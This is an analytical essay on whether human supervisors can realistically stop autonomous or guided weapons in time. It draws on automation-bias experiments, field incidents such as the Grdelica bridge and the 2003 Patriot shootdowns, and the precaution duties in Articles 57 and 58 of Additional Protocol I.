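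Explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The most effective designs in that research prompted users to check the output for themselves. Kahn and colleagues give no effect sizes for either finding.

### Mistakes that people catch

Supervisors do stop errors that a machine would make alone. In Cummings and Mitchell's easy sessions, participants struck only one withdrawn target out of nominally 24 chances. The order to spare those targets came by chat, so a person had to read the message and act on it to avoid them.

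The cadets' results support the same conclusion. If they judged the test pictures as accurately as the practice ones, then in 100 rounds where the AI was wrong, they would start with the right answer in about 77 and abandon it in about 8 of those, correctly overruling the AI in about 69. With no person involved, all 100 identifications would be wrong. The real number of correct overrulings is probably lower than 69, because the test pictures were partly obscured and the cadets had only seconds to look.

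*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, makes a general case for keeping people involved. Automated planners work faster than people but can perform poorly in unforeseen situations, where human operators can help.

In both experiments, people had information besides the machine's conclusion, either a message from a superior or their own view of the aircraft. A supervisor with clear video of the lorry also has such information, but one who sees only a map symbol marked "air-defence vehicle" has no basis for disagreeing with the machine, however attentive they are.

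### From the laboratory to combat

Little was at stake for the participants. Cummings and Mitchell paid $10 an hour and offered a $50 prize for the best performance, and the cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points. With real stakes, fear of killing a family in a lorry might make a supervisor more attentive, while fear of sparing a vehicle that then shoots down a friendly aircraft might discourage an abort.

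The participants also worked for short periods. The drone sessions lasted half an hour each, and the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. According to Kahn and colleagues, AI targeting aids helped the United States attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period in 2026. No participant in these experiments had to check targets at that pace for days on little sleep.

The experiments also largely left out rank. The cadets and civilians answered alone, without a commander present who wanted the strike to go ahead. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest studying this with teams, because the fault would lie with the organisation rather than with an individual's bias.

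Errors are also much rarer in the field than in experiments. The AI adviser in the aircraft experiments was wrong about as often as it was right, and no army would field a weapon with that error rate. If a munition chose the wrong object in one dive out of 200, researchers would need about 10,000 simulated dives to observe 50 mistakes, so they make errors common, and participants learn to expect them. As a result, participants probably perform better than supervisors would in the field. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. At one mistake in 200 dives, an operator who supervised 100 dives would have about a 61% chance of never seeing a mistake.

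## What the records of fielded weapons show

Combat involves real stakes and fatigue, which the experiments lacked, but armed forces seldom publish how many seconds a crew had or what it could see. Several of the clearest cases involve guided weapons that are not autonomous. These cases are still useful because a crew that chose the target and is watching it on video should find it easier to stop a strike than a supervisor whose weapon chooses its own target.

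### Steering a bomb away in flight

In September 2009, a British Harrier pilot in Afghanistan was guiding a Paveway IV bomb towards a moving vehicle with a Taliban leader inside when the vehicle stopped near some civilians. According to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009), the pilot steered the bomb away at the last minute and it exploded in a field, injuring nobody. Another bomb hit the Taliban leader several days later.

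StrategyPage was passing on a British announcement. More direct evidence comes from a briefing where a Royal Air Force (RAF) squadron commander showed a reporter for AIN (2009), an aviation trade publication, video of a Harrier pilot aborting an attack after release. The bomb may have been the same one StrategyPage described. The video is good evidence that the manoeuvre can work, though the RAF chose which video to show.

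A laser-guided weapon follows a spot of laser light, so whoever controls the laser can divert the weapon after release by moving the spot somewhere harmless, the lawyers Schmitt and King explain in Just Security. American crews call this a "shift cold". A bomb that steers by satellite to coordinates stored before release usually can't be diverted this way. Flight times range from under 30 seconds to over a minute. In that time, someone with enough authority has to see the civilians on live video, weigh the risk to them against the value of the target and know of a safer place to aim.

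The weapon also needs time to move sideways. A Hellfire missile, which often has a warhead of under 20 pounds, turns quickly and has a small blast. A 2,000-pound bomb turns more slowly and has to land much farther from the civilians to spare them.

US doctrine on close air support, which Schmitt and King quote, describes aborting after launch as "a procedure of last resort" that planners should not offer to decision-makers as a way of reducing civilian harm. This advice comes from a military with experience of the technique, which American crews have used in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

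On 26 March 2018, an RAF Reaper drone in Syria fired at an Islamic State vehicle and killed a civilian on a motorbike who crossed the target area "at the last minute", according to the BBC's *Syria war*. That phrase could mean two seconds or twenty. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in air strikes, reports that the only record of the strike is a written statement to Parliament on 2 May 2018. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the crew saw the motorbike too late or had time to steer the missile away.

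### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft launched two laser-guided bombs at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. Both hit a passenger train that was crossing, killing at least 10 people and injuring at least 15. A committee set up to advise the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed the attack in 2000. Its report is unusual in estimating how long a person had to stop a weapon in flight.

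General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said that the pilot was many miles away, staring at the aim point on a screen about 5 inches across, and had less than a second to react when the train appeared. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical report, questioned whether NATO's video showed events at their true speed and argued that the person guiding the bomb had considerably longer.

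The committee did not decide between the two accounts. It said that even on Wenz's estimate, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react, while flying in a fast aircraft and doing other tasks. It rejected his view that the crew had aimed at the train, because the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout. It did not find a sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb.

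The supervisor in the farmland example took 13 seconds to notice a mistake and decide what to do, so that supervisor would have hit the train too. Clark's description also suggests why the crew noticed the train so late. Someone concentrating on an aim point can easily miss what enters the picture from the side, as could a supervisor checking whether the vehicle a munition has selected is military.

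The crew already knew that the first bomb had hit a train when they released the second. According to Clark, the pilot circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward into the new aim point. Reaction time in flight mattered much less for this bomb, since the crew could have decided not to release it. Wenz estimated that the bridge was only about 50 metres long, probably shorter than the five-carriage train, so aiming at the far end offered little safety.

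The committee's members disagreed about whether releasing the second bomb involved an element of recklessness, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Amnesty International argued, in a passage reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook, that the pilot knew the train was on the bridge even if smoke hid its exact position, and that going ahead appeared to have violated Article 57.

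Two days later, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles in convoys carrying refugees near Djakovica in Kosovo for more than an hour and a half, killing about 70 to 75 people. The pilots had viewed the vehicles with the naked eye from about 15,000 feet and thought they were military. NATO said afterwards that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video, so the crews had better information on board than the view they relied on.

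The committee says the attack stopped as soon as the crews learned civilians were present. By its own timeline, someone raised a doubt at about 12:40, because Serb convoys were not usually that large, and the order to suspend attacks came at about 13:00. The last bombs it lists fell between 12:35 and 12:45. Although the order came too late for the people already hit, it could still protect others on the road. Similarly, recalling an autonomous weapon that can strike repeatedly may be worthwhile even after its first mistake.

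### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, helped the Army find out why Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

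The first was an RAF Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft's identification system, got no reply, and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

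One minute is more than four times as long as the farmland supervisor needed to notice and decide. The crew lacked information that might have led it to hold fire. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the aircraft around it. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the software fired by itself.

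The software's criteria made the error more likely because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators also found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

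The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, reports a longer interval of three minutes between the Tornado's misclassification and its destruction. This is compatible with the British figure because the three minutes include a repeated identification query and the missile's flight. The crew still had much less than three minutes to reconsider.

After losing the Tornado, commanders tried to give themselves a chance to review each shot before firing. They left Patriot units in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available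 launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

The official account differs from Hawley's. "Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet" (*The Washington Post*, 2004) describes a US Central Command summary in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered two missiles to be launched. In this account people decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's they did not realise that their order would do so. Hawley had inside knowledge but was writing a personal account 14 years later. Central Command's summary is official but does not explain how the operators made the mistake.

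An Army board later decided that the officer had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Official findings that someone could have stopped a missile in flight and failed to are rare. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. He doubts the crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18, since it believed it was shooting at a ballistic missile. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

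The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of Patriot engagements in the 2003 campaign, which matches Hawley's count of two in 11. The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. A crew that trusted every classification would have been right in nine of the 11 engagements, which helps explain why operators found the system convincing.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missiles with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate could produce a tragedy when there were millions of chances to misidentify something. The task force recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and better communications.

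After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is coming. He also thinks assigning a person to watch is not enough, because a poorly trained crew cannot tell when to intervene and the system is then fully automated in practice. An Army general described the crews' problem to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

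### A naval gun that fires within seconds

A Phalanx crew has far less than a minute to intervene. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres to a ship in 5 seconds. Sari notes that the gun searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at a target, then checks whether it has destroyed it, without operator input during the engagement.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, as a defense against an Iraqi missile. According to the Pentagon's later account, a Phalanx gun on the frigate *Jarrett* was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, two or three miles away, but injured nobody. The gun fires at least 50 rounds a second, so four rounds take less than a tenth of a second, which is too fast for the crew to react. The crew could have prevented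 the accident by keeping the gun out of automatic mode or pointing it elsewhere.

### Weapons that search for their targets

The Harpy automatically aborts its attack if the enemy crew switches off its radar, a decision in which the person who launched the Harpy has no part.

Sari compares the Harpy with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250. In his scenario, the second weapon has no assigned target and searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns.

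| | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What people decide beforehand | Which radar types to attack, where to search and how certain a match must be | Which vehicle types to attack, how certain a match must be and how to rank targets |
| What the weapon recognises | A hostile radar's signal | Features of the vehicles that its software has learned |
| What happens after a match | It attacks at once | It ranks the vehicles it has found, tracks one and confirms the match before striking |

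The Harpy recognises its target by its radar signal, which is also what defines the target category. The other weapon has to rely on visual features as a proxy for what makes a vehicle a lawful target, and these features may be misleading. A lorry can more easily look like an air-defence vehicle than transmit like an air-defence radar.

A supervisor is therefore more useful with the second weapon, and also has more time to intervene, because the weapon tracks a vehicle before striking it. According to the manufacturer, Rafael, the SPICE-250 can home in on its target either autonomously or with a person involved. When it does so autonomously, the tracking time is of no use to a supervisor.

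Sari takes these descriptions largely from the manufacturers' material and press reports. They are adequate for his purpose, which is to show how the two designs divide the work between people and machines, but they are not evidence of how reliably either weapon recognises targets or aborts in combat. His SPICE-250 scenario does not describe a known attack.

Other loitering munitions, such as the Harop and the American Switchblade, let the operator call off the attack. The Switchblade's maker, AeroVironment, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator abandon an attack and try again. Such a function can save the lorry's driver if the operator uses it early enough. The advertisement does not establish how late in a dive the function works or whether it would work over a poor link.

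### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that can dive at a target and explode. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces of the Tripoli government had used it the previous year against retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon system and said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. Many news reports said this was possibly the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people.

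The panel wrote that armed drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down and remotely engaged the retreating forces, so it did not establish which weapon hit whom. Its account of the fighting does not identify any particular Kargu-2 strike in which the software chose the target, nor anyone killed in such a strike. The drone could also fly under an operator's control, and its manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator has to approve an attack.

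Even if the drones could attack without a link to their operators, the operators may have had one and used it. The report is reasonable evidence that a weapon of this kind was present in the war, but not that one selected and struck a person when nobody could intervene. The ICRC cites the same paragraph of the report among its sources on the spread of "offensive" autonomous weapons, which is a more cautious use of it than most headlines made.

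### Drones in Ukraine

More recent claims from Ukraine concern drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen and drones that select their own targets. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. It said that operators flew the drones and that, when some lost their signal, software took over and completed the planned mission. If so, people had planned which aircraft to hit, but nobody could have called off those attacks after the link failed.

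In the same month, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets with the help of artificial intelligence, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The agency had examined the drone's components, including a small commercial computer suited to processing images. The computer makes the claim plausible, but one cannot tell from it how often the software chose a target in combat or whether an operator was watching.

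Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. A security service may want its own drones to seem sophisticated, while an intelligence agency may want the enemy's to seem alarming, especially if they contain foreign parts that sanctions should have blocked.

Aborted attacks are particularly hard to document. Armies publish drone videos mainly to show hits, and a drone that turns away leaves no damage to investigate. When a drone without a link to its operator hits the wrong vehicle, the wreckage alone may not show whether a person or the software chose that vehicle. Investigators would need the drone's stored data, which the explosion may have destroyed.

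### Whether people supervise almost all autonomous weapons

The ICRC states that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, but that sentence has no footnote. The next sentence, on defensive systems, cites a 2015 working paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, which predates the fighting in Libya and the drones of 2025. In its executive summary, the ICRC says only that people "often" supervise these weapons.

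The paper lists five kinds of weapon that are autonomous or have autonomous modes. The second column of the table below gives a person's realistic chance of stopping a particular strike once the weapon has been activated.

| Kind of weapon | Can a person stop a particular strike? |
|---|---|
| Mines | Usually not |
| Sensor-fused munitions, which fall over an area and fire at vehicles they detect | Usually not |
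| Some loitering munitions | Yes, if there is a link and enough time |
| Close-in guns on ships, such as the Phalanx | Rarely, because engagements last seconds |
| Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle | Almost never |

Like mines, sensor-fused munitions are hard to reconcile with the ICRC's statement, because they normally have no supervisor after launch. Active protection systems have a crew that can switch them off, but a rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres arrives in about a second or less, so the crew cannot assess each interception. The ICRC says that these systems and close-in guns let a user cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. This is true in that the user can switch the system off to prevent further shots, but the user can seldom stop one that has already begun.

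The statement is therefore much more convincing if "supervised" means that someone is present and can switch the weapon off than if it means that someone can recognise and prevent a mistaken strike. Patriot systems had people at the controls in 2003 and still shot down two friendly aircraft. The ICRC may well be right that most defensive systems have a supervisor, but there is no public count of autonomous weapons in use, or of their strikes, to support "almost all".

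### What governments keep secret

A reliable estimate of how often people stop weapons in time would need records of every attempt, including failures. Governments hold most of those records. Schmitt and King note that the detailed American rules for aborting after launch are usually classified. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report and kept the full version classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18.

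Governments have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who knew how late a crew could divert a bomb, or what would prompt a diversion, could move civilians into the way or time its own movements to exploit the delay. But secrecy also lets a government publicise a successful diversion while withholding comparable failures. The Harrier pilot's diverted bomb would be much weaker evidence that operators can halt a strike if it were one success in fifty attempts rather than one in two.

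## What Articles 57 and 58 say, and what "feasible" means

Governments keep many of their rules for aborting a strike secret, but the law behind them is public. IIHL (2021), a roundtable paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, calls the attacker's precautions in Article 57 "active" and the defender's in Article 58 "passive". The paper divides Article 57 into seven duties.

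The table shows whom each duty applies to, any limit in the treaty's wording, and the matching rule in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law. Only the customary version binds states outside the Protocol.

| Duty in Article 57 | Whom the text names | Limit in the text | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians (1) | Nobody | None | 15 |
| Verify that targets are military objectives (2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | "everything feasible" | 16 |
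| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm (2)(a)(ii) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | "all feasible precautions" | 17 |
| Refrain from deciding to launch a disproportionate attack (2)(a)(iii) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | None | 18 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful (2)(b) | Nobody | None | 19 |
| Give effective advance warning (2)(c) | Nobody | "unless circumstances do not permit" | 20 |
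| Choose the least dangerous of several equivalent targets (3) | Nobody | Only where a choice is possible | 21 |

At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that the duties in paragraph 2 could realistically concern only senior commanders. Switzerland entered a reservation when it ratified in 1982 but withdrew it in 2005. Sari finds that most state practice now rejects this restriction. The British military manual applies the precautions to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. The manual's test is whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack.

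A supervisor who can abort a dive has that discretion. An engineer who wrote the target profile years earlier influenced every strike but did not plan or decide upon any particular attack, so the wording fits the engineer much less well.

### From constant care to the choice of target

The duty of constant care covers whole military operations, so it applies while a munition is flying to its search area, even if the munition never strikes anything. The duty demands more care when the risk to civilians is greater, according to *Principle of precautions*, part of a legal toolkit from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. That is a reason to supervise a weapon more closely over a busy road than over open sea. But the clause prescribes no particular measure, so it does not settle whether one supervisor is enough for two munitions.

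Verification is more definite. Sari divides it into four steps: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law classes the target as a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the attacker assessed. In the farmland case, the commander can determine before launch that enemy air-defence vehicles are military objectives. The error with the lorry occurs at the last step, because the munition selects the wrong vehicle even though the commander has the right legal category.

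In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the ICTY's appeal judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and examined who had been targeted in each incident. By the same reasoning, a commander could not justify hitting the lorry by showing that most vehicles in the area were military. Under national manuals, verification can also lapse. Norway's, for example, requires attackers to identify a person again if they have lost sight of him.

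The choice of "means and methods" covers which weapon to use and how to use it, including the size of the warhead, the boundaries of the search area and the hour of launch. It is separately disputed whether Article 57 can also oblige an attacker to prefer a weapon that someone can stop. In 1972, during preparations for the conference, some government experts proposed a rule close to this, under which weapons that could seriously harm civilians would have to carry a safety device that made them harmless if they escaped their users' control. Article 57 does not require such a device.

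The proportionality rule is not limited to what is feasible. A planner who expects excessive civilian harm may not launch the attack, even if there is no other way to destroy the target. According to the ICRC, the expected harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, wherever and whenever they occur. The military advantage weighed against that harm can sometimes be wider than that of a single strike. If several munitions are searching for radars as part of one assault on an air-defence network, the planner may consider the whole assault when judging the value of each strike. The planner must judge unrelated strikes by the same munition one by one.

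These calculations depend on facts about the target's surroundings. The same air-defence vehicle could be a lawful target in an empty field but an unlawful one beside a crowded clinic, and at launch the commander doesn't know in which setting the munition will find it.

Warnings are poorly suited to a munition that searches for a long time. If a commander broadcasts to farmers that a munition will be overhead for two hours, air-defence crews can also hear it and hide, so the commander could argue that the circumstances do not permit a warning. The warning might also send families onto the road while the munition is searching. In 1975, Egypt and seven other states wanted warnings to give civilians a reasonable time limit, and Egypt pointed out that British and French troops had given one in 1956. The final text requires only that a warning be "effective" and given in advance.

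The last duty is to choose, from several equivalent targets, the one whose attack would least endanger civilians. During the negotiations, Canada's delegate found it difficult to imagine when such a choice would arise, and the Dutch delegate said that he found the paragraph hard to understand. A weapon that ranks the targets it finds could face this choice. Suppose a munition detects two identical air-defence vehicles, one in open country and one beside a farmhouse, and its software prefers whichever matches the target profile more closely. It may then choose the vehicle beside the farmhouse only because its sensors have a clearer view of it. Sari points out that people cannot fully discharge this duty before the weapon has ranked the actual targets. They can at least make danger to civilians one of the ranking criteria, if the software can detect buildings such as the farmhouse.

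### How an absolute duty became a feasible one

The ICRC's 1973 draft of the Protocol offered governments two versions of the duty to identify targets. In the stricter one, those who planned or decided upon an attack "shall ensure" that the targets were military objectives. In the other, they would have to take all reasonable steps to ensure this. Finland and the Soviet Union preferred the stricter version, although Finland's delegate conceded that it might create practical difficulties. Britain's delegate objected that "shall ensure" implied an absolute and unrealistic obligation.

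Belgium's delegate said that precautions in attack were obligations of means, which civil law distinguishes from obligations of result. An obligation of means requires every effort towards an outcome without guaranteeing it. A doctor, for example, owes a patient careful treatment but not a cure. A haulier who undertakes to deliver a crate normally has an obligation of result, so only something like force majeure, an overwhelming event outside the haulier's control, excuses a failure to deliver it.

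The committee agreed on a duty to "do everything feasible to verify" the target, and adopted the article on 14 March 1975 by 66 votes to none, with three abstentions. An attacker who does everything feasible and still hits the lorry has therefore not breached the duty to verify, but skipping a feasible check is a breach even if the vehicle turns out to be a real air-defence vehicle.

Most delegates preferred "feasible" to "reasonable", and according to the committee's report, it was intended to mean "practicable or practically possible". That left open how far a commander could set a precaution aside because of its military disadvantages. In 1980, governments adopted a fuller definition in the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. These define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in view of all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian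 and military considerations". Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, among others, declared a similar understanding when they ratified Additional Protocol I.

According to an ICRC blog post (2021), the ICTY in the Stanislav Galić case recognised this definition as the established position of states. India's delegate at the conference, also cited in the post, said that the rules did not require precautions beyond an attacker's capabilities.

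The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 gives examples of the circumstances that help determine whether a precaution is feasible. They include the minefield's effect on local civilians for as long as it exists, possible protective measures such as fencing and monitoring, the availability of alternatives, and the military need for the minefield. The list applies only to mines and similar devices, so it does not bind anyone launching a loitering munition. It is still a useful model because a mine also strikes long after the last human decision, and governments agreed that a commander must consider the whole period of danger and the alternatives.

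### What a commander may weigh

Military considerations can legitimately limit what is feasible. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to judge whether they have done enough to verify a target by considering what reconnaissance and intelligence resources are available, how complete and reliable their information is, and how much risk the force would run by gathering more. Norway's manual also mentions the need to protect one's own forces. Sari adds the availability of weapons and competing demands on scarce sensors.

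Before launching over the farmland, for example, the commander could send a reconnaissance drone to look at the road. The commander has to send a drone that is not in use, but may have to do without one if the only drone is guiding wounded soldiers out of an ambush.

The standard is therefore more demanding for a well-equipped army than for a poor one, even if both use the same munition. But a lack of equipment is not a complete excuse. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, including the attack on the Grdelica bridge, concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct the forces to use the technical means they have. The lawyer Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, goes further and argues that states must develop such capabilities in keeping with their resources. On her argument, a rich state that sent out crews without cameras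 year after year could not use the lack of images as an excuse.

Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An investigator who knows that the vehicle was a lorry must therefore ask what the operator could have known before the strike.

The law is less clear about how much danger soldiers must accept to protect civilians. Suppose an operator has lost the munition's video and could restore it by driving to a hilltop within range of enemy guns. If there is a village in the search area, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the crew would hardly excuse staying put, but a one-in-two chance probably would. The definition requires the commander to consider both humanitarian and military considerations, but doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other.

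### How sure an attacker has to be

Governments also disagree about how much doubt may remain after all feasible checks. Sari collects the main positions:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol (1987) | Seek more information even if there is only slight doubt |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | No attack where there is substantial doubt |
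| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, not mere speculation |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, and that the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm a misidentification would do. This makes sense for a human decision about one target, but it is harder to apply to a munition whose operator has to set a single matching threshold before launch, without knowing whether the munition will detect an isolated vehicle or one in a village street.

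A weapon's accuracy on a test range doesn't show whether it meets any of these standards. Suppose that one air-defence vehicle and nine lorries of similar shape pass through the search area. The munition recognises 85% of air-defence vehicles but also mistakes 5% of such lorries for them. On average it will make 0.85 correct matches and 0.45 false ones, so any given match has about a 65% chance of being right. With 20 lorries, the average number of false matches would rise to one, and the chance would fall to 46%.

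The same munition would thus meet Norway's standard when traffic is light but not when it is heavy. It would probably fall short of reasonable certainty in either case. To judge this in advance, the commander needs the test results and a fairly good estimate of the traffic.

### The duty to cancel has no "feasible" in it

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes ..." that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. This clause does not include the word "feasible", but the ICRC's customary Rule 19 requires each party to do "everything feasible to cancel or suspend" an unlawful attack. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons uses this softer wording and cites both the rule and the treaty clause for it.

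The 1973 draft of the clause had a similar limit, requiring "those who launch an attack" to cancel or suspend it "if possible". Finland, Sweden, Brazil and Romania proposed deleting those two words, and Mauritania's delegate called them too lax. Australia wanted to keep them. The American delegate was surprised by the objections because he regarded a duty to act "if possible" as the highest degree of obligation. He warned that without the phrase, some legal systems would require only what was reasonable. The committee still adopted a text without it. Its report explains the word "feasible" only in connection with verifying targets and choosing means and methods.

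None of this obliges an attacker to do the impossible. Finland's delegate, who wanted the words removed, accepted that mitigating circumstances might apply in exceptional cases where nobody could stop an attack, but he thought it better not to say so in the treaty. Egypt's delegate agreed that no one could be expected to do the impossible, but feared that the phrase would invite abuse. Force majeure excuses a failure to meet even an obligation of result, in the Belgian delegate's sense. If the munition over the farmland is out of contact, its operator does not breach this clause merely by failing to call it back, though the earlier decision to launch such a weapon may raise other questions.

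The missing word "feasible" matters when an abort is possible but would put the attacker at a disadvantage. Suppose the link works, but the enemy will locate the transmitter as soon as the operator sends the abort command, and will then shell it. Under Rule 19, the commander could argue that the danger to the crew made the abort infeasible, because feasibility depends partly on military considerations. The treaty's wording leaves no obvious room for that argument, because the operator can send the command and the attack "shall be cancelled".

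For a party to the Protocol, the safer assumption is that it must stop an attack it knows to be unlawful whenever it can, because the negotiators removed a limiting phrase from the draft after several delegations complained that it weakened the duty. A lawyer defending the commander could still argue that precautions are obligations of means, as the Belgian delegate said, so the limit of feasibility applies to all of them. That reading is reasonable, and the ICRC's use of the softer wording supports it.

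The draft treated those who launch an attack separately from those who plan it because, as the ICRC explained in 1973, the planners' observations might have been partly wrong, or circumstances might have changed profoundly since. Whoever launched the attack would be better placed to notice. Both problems can arise with an autonomous weapon, but by the time either becomes apparent, there may be nobody in that position. The person who launched the munition may be many kilometres away and have less information than its software receives.

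### Who has to notice

Britain's delegate wanted the duty phrased in the passive so that it would bind every commander with authority to cancel, particularly those at the rear, who often had better intelligence than the people carrying out the attack. The Dutch delegate agreed, and the clause does not specify who must act. In the farmland case, a headquarters that learns of refugees on the road must therefore act if it has the authority, even if the operator sees only empty fields. Britain also proposed applying the precautions to the "execution" of an attack instead of its "launching", because it considered the obligation to continue throughout. The adopted text uses neither word and introduces the precautions "with respect to attacks".

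The duty to cancel begins only when the problem "becomes apparent". For that to happen, information about the target must exist, reach someone who can act, and be reasonably clear in meaning. Clear video of the lorry may meet all three conditions, but a map symbol does not.

If the video is clear but a tired supervisor misses the lorry, the answer depends on whether "apparent" means what the supervisor noticed or what anyone watching should have noticed. Brazil proposed "if they perceive", which would have pointed to what the person actually noticed. The committee kept the impersonal phrase, which leaves room to argue that an error in plain view was apparent even though the supervisor missed it. The text does not settle the question, and Mackworth's experiment on long watches suggests that it would come up often.

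The duty to cancel an attack may never arise if nobody is watching. Taken alone, this duty would give operators a reason not to watch the video, since watching may oblige them to stop the attack. The duties of constant care and verification close much of this gap by requiring an attacker to look when looking is feasible. The ICRC holds that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, to the extent feasible, during the attack. It argues that instructions issued beforehand are not enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues.

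A weapon may also record evidence that no person sees. If the munition's camera captures children in the back of the lorry but the software is built to detect only the shape of a vehicle, it is hard to say that the error has become apparent to anyone. If the software flagged the children and sent an alert, the problem would become apparent when the alert reached someone. A design that logged the flag but continued the dive without alerting anyone would be very difficult to reconcile with constant care.

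### Article 58 and an automatic gun near a town

Article 58 requires the party exposed to attack, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to remove civilians and civilian objects under its control from the vicinity of military objectives, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions against the dangers of military operations. The ICRC's customary Rules 22 to 24 cover the same three duties.

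In the 1973 draft, the phrase about feasibility applied only to the general duty to take precautions. The committee extended it to all three duties because delegates from small and crowded countries said their countries would find it difficult to separate civilians from military objectives. Others replied that large countries would often find it difficult or impossible too. Romania had wanted to delete the phrase, which it considered ambiguous. The committee also agreed that the article applies wherever a party has effective control, including territory it occupies.

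An army might install an automatic gun like the Phalanx at an airfield one kilometre from a town. Its operators, like a ship's crew, would have only seconds to react and could not veto each engagement. Article 57 would apply to the gun's fire, since the Protocol defines "attacks" to include acts of violence in defence. Article 58 would apply to the army's measures to protect the townspeople, and it clearly covers citizens of the army's own country.

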